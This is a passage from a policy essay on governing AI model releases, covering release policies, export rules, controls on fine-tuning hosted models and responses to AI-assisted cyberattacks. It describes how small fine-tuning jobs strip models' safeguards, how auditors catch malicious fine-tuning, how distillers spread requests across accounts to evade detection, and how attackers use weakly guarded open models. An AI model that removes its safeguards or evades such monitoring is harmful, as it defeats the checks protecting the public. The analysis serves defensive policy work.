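DeepSeek could avoid most of this by doing a red-line analysis of every model above a fixed level of ability, whatever its rivals have published. Its policy already partly addresses the problem, because DeepSeek plans to record with each risk estimate how severe and likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the model adds to the risk, both by itself and cumulatively. An honest cumulative estimate would show whether a series of small increases in risk had added up to a large one.

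Replacing the tiers entirely with an absolute scale would be harder. The IAEA based its scale on calculated radiation doses, but there is no comparable way to calculate how many hospitals a gang could break into with a given model, because that depends on the gang's skill and the hospitals' defences. A red-line analysis therefore relies on judgement throughout, and 程 points out that nobody has settled how to measure the safety margin.

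### Who checks the developer

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The company also promises to keep the staff who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases. This is better than letting the product team test its own work, but everyone who must approve a release still works for a company that benefits from it.

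The policy sets no fixed numerical limits, and according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the strongest models. DeepSeek promises to summarise the test results and explain its decision in the document that accompanies each model. Outsiders can test the weights only after they are released. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will follow such rules strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

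Even honest companies will sometimes misjudge a model, and the number of developers matters here. Suppose ten companies have each trained an equally dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The actual figure would be lower, because the companies use similar tests and their mistakes would overlap. But if one company carelessly releases a dangerous model, the other nine cannot undo the release by withholding theirs. DeepSeek's policy would work better if its rivals adopted something similar, and two appear to be moving that way. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced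 models because of the risks of open release.

### China's export rules

With Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, China's government began requiring companies to register certain transfers of technology abroad. The commerce and science ministries also proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires permission. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November, and the registration requirement applies in the meantime.

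A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV and quoted by Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters
- it is among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would meet the size condition. It probably wouldn't meet the first. By the usual rule of thumb, K3 would reach 10²⁶ calculations only after training on this many tokens:

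10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 160 trillion

Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

A model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. By October, GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in hacking ability, but it has 320 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the proposed limit, so the rules could cover it only through the ranking. A developer could also stay under the limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, much as the American investigators used fake companies to order amounts of radioactive material just below the limit for stricter checks.

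The ranking is harder to get around, but it has the same weakness as DeepSeek's tiers. It covers only the top ten models, however dangerous the eleventh becomes. A model can also drop off the list when other companies release better ones.

Other parts of the proposal are meant more to protect secrets than to prevent misuse. Companies could not export models trained on "core data", China's legal term for the data most important to national security and the economy. They would need permission to export models of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. The ministries also want to ban exports of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

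China's commerce ministry gives preventing misuse as one reason for the rules, citing systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the rules cover transferring the technology, not using it. Foreigners could still use a restricted Chinese model through an app, a website or their own software, as long as the weights stayed with the provider.

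Open releases would get a simplified licensing procedure, and anything already public would be exempt. Nobody would need permission for the existing copies of K3, for example. The exemption is realistic, since an export ban on files that anyone can download would achieve nothing. It also means the rules can only affect future releases.

DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, were the first companies reported to have registered. On 22 October, six days after registration began, the CCTV-linked account wrote that both had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The government may already have known their models well, but six days is very little time for a serious safety evaluation, so the registration was probably closer to a notification than a test.

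The simplified procedure could still become stricter. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials had already discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. An export ban on open weights would amount to a ban on publishing them, because a file on a public website in China can also be downloaded abroad.

### The United States and the European Union

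In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the controls. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

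Under this approach, for many countries, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a single customer there, but could have published them worldwide without one. American export law has long excluded published information. The department also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time, when the best open-weight models were much weaker than they are now.

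In June 2026 a US government order took two of Anthropic's hosted models offline. Anthropic could comply by cutting off access on its own servers, but Moonshot could not have withdrawn K3 after publishing its weights. The government's voluntary review of new models reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, even though their release cannot be reversed.

The European Union's AI Act gives open models lighter duties unless they are among the most powerful. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open licence does not have to write the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires, though it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test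 the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, that could end the official download but could not retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

| | Who decides | What brings closer scrutiny | Hosted models | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
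| DeepSeek's policy | A company committee | Matching or beating rivals' models | Separate approval | Stricter conditions as ability rises |
| China's proposal | Government ministries | Size, training, ranking or sensitive data | Outside the rules | Simplified licence |
| US rule of January 2025, withdrawn | The Commerce Department | 10²⁶ training calculations, for closed models | Rule covered the weights, not ordinary use | Exempt |
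| EU AI Act | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | 10²⁵ training calculations | Full duties | Lighter duties below the threshold |

### Registering releases and registering copies

A register of releases could be fairly short, with the developer entering the model's name, size, release date, licence, safety test results and a contact person. The American tracking system for radioactive sources starts with a similar entry, in which the manufacturer records a new source. A government would know who had released what, and if developers had to register a month in advance, officials would have time to test the model and object.

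Such a register would also help after a release. If researchers discovered that a model had a dangerous capability its developer had missed, officials would know whom to ask about it and which later models might share it.

The American system relies on the sender and the recipient both reporting a transfer, but registering copies of a model would be quite different. Someone who shares a copy of K3 still has it, so nothing is missing from the sender's stock, and neither person has any reason to report the event.

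Open-weight models also have too many copies to keep track of. The American register covers about 80,000 quantities of radioactive material held by roughly 960 licensees. One open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, was downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Many of these downloads were probably automatic or repeated, but even so, people could make more new copies of one popular model in a week than the register has entries.

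Model weights also have no good substitute for a serial number. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, can identify exact copies, but changing a single weight changes the hash. A model that has been fine-tuned, or compressed to run on a smaller computer, therefore no longer matches the register. A developer could hide a more durable mark in the weights, but inspectors would need to obtain the file or query the model to check for it.

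China's registration covers transfers by exporters, so it is a register of releases. Its value will depend on whether officials examine the entries before the weights go online. It should not be judged on tracing private copies, because it has no means of doing so.

### Can websites and cloud companies stop the spread?

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites such as Hugging Face. These sites can refuse to distribute a file. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model its creator had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum.

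However, a website can't serve as a chokepoint if people can get the model elsewhere, as they could with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta offered the model only to researchers it had approved, but within about a week somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network, where downloaders pass pieces of the file to one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights continued to circulate, and no single site could have stopped them.

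Today's largest models are much bigger than LLaMA and so take longer to share. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, downloading K3 would take about 35 hours, which is inconvenient but hardly a barrier. GLM-5.3, compressed to 160 GB, would take under four hours.

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can do more before a release than after it. It could require evidence of safety tests before it accepts a powerful model, and could hold the file for two weeks so that outside experts can examine it. A reputable developer would probably cooperate, because its customers expect to find its models there. A developer that wanted to avoid the tests could use its own site or one in another country, so Hugging Face's rules would delay it very little.

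Blocking files by their hash is easy to evade because a small change to the weights gives the file a new hash that isn't on the banned list. Lead shielding can similarly hide a radioactive source from a scrapyard's detector. A hosting site could instead test the abilities of each uploaded model, but this would be expensive with thousands of uploads.

Cloud companies rent out powerful chips, which are scarcer than storage. K3 needs at least a dozen of these chips to run quickly, and most people would rent them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, and a similar check could make it harder for a known criminal group to rent chips. It would do less against a group that used stolen identities or rented from a company abroad.

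Knowing who a customer is also doesn't tell a cloud company what the customer is doing. A company that rents out a whole server normally can't see whether the customer is using it to run K3 or a weather forecast. The sealed-off chips that help a developer protect secret weights would hide a gang's copy of K3 from the cloud company too.

Companies such as Fireworks, which run open-weight models for customers, are in a better position because they know which models they offer and can filter requests and close accounts. They handle trillions of tokens a day, so rules for these companies would cover much ordinary use and some careless misuse. But a determined attacker would rent chips directly instead, or choose a model small enough to run without rented hardware.

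This leaves the developer as the only effective point of control over open weights. People can use K3 only because Moonshot decided to publish it, and very few companies could have made that decision. After release, websites and cloud companies can make misuse slower and more expensive, which may discourage casual users.

### Freedom of speech

A licensing rule for open releases would require a company to get the government's permission before publishing a model's weights. American courts call this a prior restraint and are very reluctant to allow it. A developer could cite *Junger v. Daley*, which held that source code is protected speech, and argue that weights deserve the same protection.

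Courts have accepted some limits on publishing code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech but found that the order targeted what the program did when run. A government could defend a rule on model weights in the same way, particularly if the rule depended on a model's tested abilities rather than the subjects it covers. The rule would still have to be no broader than necessary, and a licence requirement for all models above a certain size might well fail that test.

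The closest parallel to blocking the release of a model is a 1979 case about nuclear weapons. In March a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In September a newspaper printed similar material, and the government dropped the case. The court was willing to stop a publication when the danger seemed great enough, but its order became pointless once someone else published. A ban on one model would face the same problem if an equally capable one were released abroad.

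This objection does not apply to DeepSeek's policy, because a company is free not to publish its own work. It is weaker against a register that requires only notice and safety information, though forced disclosure can raise separate legal questions.

### How strict should the rules be?

Release rules limited to models that fail safety tests would affect very few developers. A small company that fine-tunes a model for clinics, for example, would not have to apply for anything. The main argument for such rules is that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, so the developer has to discover any serious danger before publication.

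Restricting releases works better against some dangers than others. Withholding one model that is good at hacking may delay the danger by only a few months before a rival publishes something comparable. In biology, the danger lasts longer and fewer legitimate users need the knowledge, so a release rule that began there would protect more and be less of a burden than one that covered every programming model good enough to find security flaws.

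The most serious difficulty is that one country's rules don't bind developers in another. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing a certain kind of model while Chinese companies kept publishing them, American users would download the Chinese ones. An agreement on a few shared limits would deal with this. The two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI in September 2026, according to AsiaOne. This falls far short of a common rule on releases, but they could start by exchanging test results for models that either side considers close to a red line.

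Others would prefer the same rules for hosted and open-weight models of equal ability. Hosted models also cause harm, their safeguards sometimes fail, and thieves could steal their weights. A rule based on ability is also harder to avoid by changing the licence. But identical duties would affect the two kinds of developer very differently. Requiring both to monitor use would effectively ban open weights, while requiring only what both could do would give up the advantages of hosting. It makes more sense to apply the same safety tests and limit on acceptable harm to both, but count only the safeguards that will still work in each case. DeepSeek's separate approvals come close to this, and Concordia AI's test of the shutdown script shows why one approval would not be enough.

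The argument for leaving releases alone is partly economic. Open-weight models let small companies compete without paying a large AI developer for every request, and they let researchers examine how a model works internally. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so patient records never leave its control. DeepSeek makes several of these points and adds that users become less dependent on any single provider. It has a commercial interest in making this case, as do companies that sell hosted models when they warn about open ones.

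Customers who depend on a single provider can lose access to its models. When the US government's order took Anthropic's two models offline in June, customers could do nothing to keep them running. A hospital in Kenya or Brazil that relies on a hosted American or Chinese model could lose it because of a decision in Washington or Beijing. If the hospital ran downloaded weights on its own hardware, it could keep using the model. For countries that can't afford to train a leading model, this is a strong reason to oppose a general ban.

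It is a weaker reason to oppose tests before release. A hospital that needs an independent model for medical notes doesn't need the model that is best at hacking. In many cases it could use a six-month-old model, which nobody can withdraw.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, concluded in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The models it considered were far less capable than GLM-5.3, so its conclusion is out of date, but its advice to prepare still makes sense. To stop a dangerous release, a government needs to know about it in advance, have staff who can test the model within weeks, and decide beforehand what result would count as a failure.

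## How can fine-tuning access be controlled when the provider keeps the weights?

Customers can fine-tune a hosted model while the provider keeps the resulting weights, much as a company can have surgical gloves sterilised at a plant that keeps the cobalt. On Microsoft's cloud service, for instance, customers can't download a hosted model they have fine-tuned, but each has exclusive use of its own version and can delete it.

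The provider can limit fine-tuning to customers it approves, screen their training data, test the finished model, monitor its use and switch it off. But each of these controls lets some misuse through, and together they can burden honest customers.

### The 2023 study

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that a little fine-tuning could undo a model's safeguards, which was early evidence that hosted models needed controls on fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the developers' own policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the answers.

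Training on 10 to 100 openly harmful examples removed most of the safeguards from both models, even for kinds of requests the examples did not cover. Ten examples with no openly harmful content had much the same effect. OpenAI requires at least ten examples for fine-tuning, and training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten cost less than $0.20.

Fine-tuning on ordinary public datasets, meant only to make a model more useful, also weakened its safeguards, though not as much. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with learning to refuse.

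Both models are now old, but the problem with harmless data has persisted. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on about 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safeguards.

A provider that keeps the weights can still change its service after a weakness in fine-tuning is found. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, and OpenAI could change its service for every customer, while Meta could not change the copies of Llama-2 that people had already downloaded. Gomes argues from the 2023 results that restricting open-weight models misses the real problem, because any model that customers can fine-tune has the same weakness. This is true of the training itself, but it overlooks the provider's ability to respond afterwards.

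### Which models customers may fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the platform, and in July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI's published timeline, which gives no reason for the closure, nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job after 6 January 2027.

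OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only the GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025, as available for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will stop working on 14 January, when OpenAI retires the original models. A customer who fine-tuned one of them on the last permitted day could use it for about a week.

Anthropic's fine-tuning offer is also narrow. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024.

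Google, by contrast, opened fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash in preview in June 2026, about a month after the model's general release, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

Offering only old or small models limits what an attacker can gain, because removing a weak model's refusals does not make it good at hacking. It also limits what honest customers can gain. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which set a record on a programming test after fine-tuning on expert solutions.

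### Screening the training data

Providers usually run a classifier over the customer's dataset and reject it if too much of the content looks harmful. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes automatic checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the data fails, Microsoft stops the job, tells the customer which categories caused the problem and does not charge for the training. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

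Such filters catch openly harmful examples, but they can miss a dataset that conceals its content or whose purpose is clear only when its examples are considered together. They also let through the harmless data that weakens safeguards by accident. Stricter filtering would not solve this, because the provider would have to reject many ordinary datasets.

The provider can instead strengthen the model against tampering before any customer trains it. It only has to do this once, and it doesn't need to see anyone's data. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) tested several such defences on a version of Llama-2 and found trade-offs between them, with none best overall. A hosted model has an advantage here because a downloaded model's tamper resistance has to work by itself.

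### Testing the fine-tuned model

After a customer fine-tunes a model, OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including self-harm, sensitive data and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft runs a similar test using simulated conversations.

A standard test can miss a model that misbehaves only when prompted in a particular way. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) evaluates an AI agent as a more flexible auditor. The agent can read the training data, compare the model's answers before and after training, and design tests based on what it finds. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

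The researchers used eight malicious fine-tuning jobs that had passed existing checks, plus five harmless ones. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, audited each job 20 times with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Malicious jobs detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| A standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
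| The data, both models and a tailored safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The best detection rate, 56.2%, depends on allowing one false alarm. Each set of tools was used in only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one audit. If the provider allowed no false alarms, the auditor with every tool would detect only 6.2%. The simpler set of tools in the third row looks more dependable.

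Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when malicious jobs are rare. Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs and 20 are malicious:

20 × 0.562 ≈ 11 correct alarms

9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

Only about one alarm in ten would be correct, so the provider should have a person review the alarms before closing any accounts. Reviewing 111 jobs is still far easier than reviewing 10,000. Nine malicious jobs would get through, though a more capable auditor than Claude Sonnet 4 might miss fewer.

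The provider can also compare the weights before and after training, which does not depend on asking the model the right question. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) proposes a score based on how the weights change. One of its tests compares models trained on the same prompts but with example answers that either comply or refuse, a difference that a filter checking only the prompts would miss.

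Test results can also vary for reasons unrelated to danger. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined whether safety scores stay the same when minor details of the training change, and found that fine-tuning made results less consistent across 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. A customer reported in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that a model had failed OpenAI's test after an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. A reply said OpenAI had issued an update to prevent a recurrence.

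### Monitoring use and ending access

Monitoring can catch harmful use of a model that passed every test. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can tag each request with a code for the user who sent it. If a user's requests look suspicious, OpenAI can delay the answer while it runs more checks, or block that user, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. After repeated violations, the whole business can lose access. This gives the business a reason to supervise its users, but losing access could also punish colleagues who did nothing wrong.

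If the provider discovers a dangerous fine-tuned model, it can switch the model off. It does not have to track down copies, as long as it has kept the weights secure. However, switching the model off does not delete instructions or software the model has already produced, and a customer who has saved enough of its answers can use them to train another model.

### Lessons from radioactive sources

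| | Radioactive source | Fine-tuned hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the customer | A regulator | The provider selling the service |
| Who holds the item | The customer | The provider |
| Evidence of misuse | Holders' reports, inspections and missing stock | Training data, test results and records of use |
| How to end access | Find the source and collect it | Switch the model off |

The provider knows much more about its customer's model than a regulator knows about a hospital's radioactive source. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the think tank International Center for Law & Economics, argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to stop abuse. But the provider earns money from the customers it is supposed to check, whereas a radiation regulator does not sell sources. An outside inspector could reduce this conflict of interest by auditing a sample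 of fine-tuning jobs, including some that the provider approved.

The undercover purchases of radioactive material showed that a copy of a licence proves little until someone checks it with the regulator that issued it. If a customer who wants to fine-tune a model on virus research uploads a laboratory's registration certificate, the provider should confirm the registration with the issuing authority. It should then contact the laboratory, using details from the official record, to check that the applicant works there.

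The same tests showed why a seller needs to add up small orders. OpenAI lets customers start a new fine-tuning job from an already fine-tuned model, so a provider should consider all the training a model has received. It should also add up the jobs and requests from accounts that appear to belong to one customer. Shared payment details or very similar requests can link such accounts, but students at one university may also share a network and send similar requests, so the provider has to be careful not to mistake separate customers for one.

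### Distillation through many accounts

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of collecting billions of tokens from American models and using the answers to train their own. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies allege that the companies avoided detection by spreading their requests across many accounts and services.

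According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. When a provider blocked one route, they switched automatically to another.

Limits on individual accounts would do little against this. Suppose a company wants five billion tokens and uses 1,000 accounts for 100 days:

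5 × 10⁹ ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 50,000 tokens per account per day

A programmer could easily use that much. The agencies therefore advise providers to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and new accounts that immediately reach their limits. They also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since each may see only a small part of a campaign.

They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could make the answers less useful for training, but wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. Asking customers for more identification first would be fairer.

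The dispute over distillation is mainly about permission. The American agencies allege that the Chinese companies broke the American providers' terms of use and evaded their restrictions, but they also call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique". Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. OpenAI's guide to fine-tuning explains how to train a small model on a larger one's answers, and Google introduced a distillation service for Gemini in May 2026.

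Some details of the accusation are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI's first version of GPT-5 is dated August 2025.

The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 became available on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so the data probably affected only the later stages of training. The benefit could still be large, because late training can improve a model considerably.

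It is also uncertain how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese companies' development. The agencies call it the "critical core" of that development, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

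### Access for verified users

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, so in April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was much better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

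The organisations found thousands of flaws, but repairs have been slow. By November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Only about 4% were marked as fixed. Early access to a dangerous capability is much less useful if maintainers can't keep up with the reports.

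The exclusive period was also short. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic has since added another form of verified access, the Cyber Verification Program. According to a later version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, verified organisations can use several generally available Claude models for defensive security work without the usual restrictions. Ordinary customers keep access to the same models, so the program excludes fewer people than Glasswing did.

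Providers could apply this approach to fine-tuning. Any customer could train a model to write in a certain style, but only verified customers could train one on virus research or exploiting software. The provider would still have to monitor verified customers, because an employee could misuse the account or sell access to it. Britain's cyber security agency reported in November that attackers were using illicitly resold access to models.

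### The costs to honest customers

A customer that fine-tunes a hosted model has to give the provider its training data. The company that turns doctors' dictations into notes would have to upload records from clinics. Microsoft limits the intrusion by running its safety tests in private workspaces and recording only whether a model passed. But if the service keeps nothing else, an investigator cannot later compare suspicious jobs from different customers.

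Stronger models may come with closer monitoring of ordinary use. In June 2026 Google updated its privacy documentation to describe how it logs requests and answers for models such as Claude Mythos and Opus. A law firm or hospital may reasonably decide that it can't accept this logging, even if its use is legitimate.

Filters also block legitimate work. In a question on Microsoft's support site, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reported that the training check had rejected 70 examples for violence, although Ayala's organisation needed them to teach its classifier to recognise violent messages. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to adjust the filters on its finished models, but this permission did not cover the training data.

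Unexplained refusals are harder to deal with. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected clean files without making clear what was wrong. These individual complaints do not show how often mistakes happen. A large company can ask its account manager to investigate, but a small one may lose the time and money it spent preparing the data.

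Verification can favour large organisations too. A two-person security firm may do valuable work without a compliance department or a well-known name. Providers could let a university or professional body vouch for such users, as long as they check with the institution that the endorsement is real. OpenAI's decision to exclude newcomers first was particularly hard on small companies that had not yet tried fine-tuning, because they could not get access even if they were verified.

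Some of these customers will use open-weight models instead. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists several Gemma 4 models that customers can train on Google's servers, and Amazon offers Meta's Llama models. Providers can screen these jobs too, but customers can download the original weights and train them privately.

Gomes warns that restrictions without a good alternative push people to places with less oversight. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey was about employers' bans, so it does not show that stricter checks on fine-tuning would have the same effect, but it suggests that many ordinary users will go elsewhere if the approved service is too inconvenient. A provider that rejects a harmless job may lose the chance to spot a safeguard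 the customer has accidentally weakened.

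## What can be done about copies that cannot be recalled?

Once a capable model is on thousands of machines, nobody can take it back, but people can still limit the harm. Researchers can watch for modified versions, and victims can report attacks to a shared database. Suppliers can guard the steps an attacker must still take after using the model, such as buying synthetic DNA, and likely targets can make themselves harder to attack. Cyberattacks are the best test of these measures because criminals already use open-weight models to carry them out.

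### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Three of its staff explained in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks". These connect an AI model to hacking tools. The model chooses a command, the framework runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to try next.

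Security testers originally used these programs to look for weaknesses with the owner's permission. Attackers now combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). These resellers sell access to hosted models without the provider's permission.

An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows how little skill it can take to hack a target with an AI model. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said the attacker simply named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a flaw that let it insert its own commands into a database. Loui added that many groups get by with older open models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

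The NCSC found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and it judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough.

The warning does not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so it is hard to say how many of these attacks would have failed if no company had published its weights. The difference matters because a provider can at least close a resold account.

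### Watching for modified models and their use

Casper and colleagues want better tools for tracing where a model came from and how people use it. A researcher could start with public copies, for example by searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" models, since people who remove a model's refusals often advertise the fact. The researcher could then identify each model's parent by comparing its weights with those of known models, and test what the modified model will do.

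Defenders would learn from this what an unskilled attacker can download today, and Hugging Face could remove the worst versions. Defenders would not learn anything about a version that a gang modified and kept to itself.

Investigators can learn more by looking for the harm itself. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. Investigators can find such images even when they can't find the computer that made them. But they can't rely on labels to identify the images as AI-generated, because users of open-weight models can remove any labelling, as Tse and colleagues note.

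Decoys do a similar job for cyberattacks. In seven countries, VulnCheck set up fake installations of OpenEMR, a free patient-records program used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. In November 2026 VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in the program, and attackers began exploiting five of them on the decoys within 24 hours. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses over 23 days.

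A decoy can detect a danger even when nobody knows who had it before, as a radiation monitor at a scrapyard does. However, the evidence it collects doesn't always show whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model. Current frameworks are also easy to detect because they make so many attempts, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

Monitoring can also help honest users. When a developer fixes a flaw in an open-weight model, the fix reaches only the people who choose to install it, as Tse and colleagues point out. A company that uses the model in software for clinics may never hear about the problem. Developers could let such companies sign up for safety notices, much as carmakers contact owners about a recall.

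### Reporting incidents

The IAEA's incident database is a useful model for AI, but reporting to it is voluntary, and most member states reported nothing in 2025. AI incidents would also be harder to report, because a hospital that finds its files locked may not know that an AI model was involved, while a factory that loses a gauge knows what is missing.

Reports would therefore have to come from investigators as well as victims. For the Argentine attack, a useful entry would give the date, the type of organisation, the flaw, how long the attack took and the damage. It would also record the framework, the model, whether somebody had modified the model, and how investigators knew.

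Investigators can usually identify an open-weight model only if the attacker leaves files behind or the police seize a computer, but the provider of a hosted model has records of requests. The database would therefore probably overstate the share of misuse that involves hosted models, just as the IAEA's probably overstates the share of losses that happen in transport.

An AI database should accept reports from several kinds of organisation and merge duplicates, because a single organisation's list can miss attacks. For example, the US cyber agency CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited. When Baines wrote, it contained none of the OpenEMR flaws, although VulnCheck had seen attacks on eight of them.

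It should also record when each incident happened and when somebody reported it. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploited flaws, dates each flaw by when a catalogue first listed it, which may be long after the first attack. Late reports similarly made the IAEA's 2025 total look like a sudden increase.

Victims will hesitate to report attacks if they expect a lawsuit or bad publicity. One solution is to publish only a summary and send the details confidentially to people who can act on them. Companies that run essential services could be required to report serious attacks, while researchers and smaller firms report voluntarily. Someone must also have the staff to follow up on the reports, which Thailand's radiation regulator lacked.

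### Guarding the later steps

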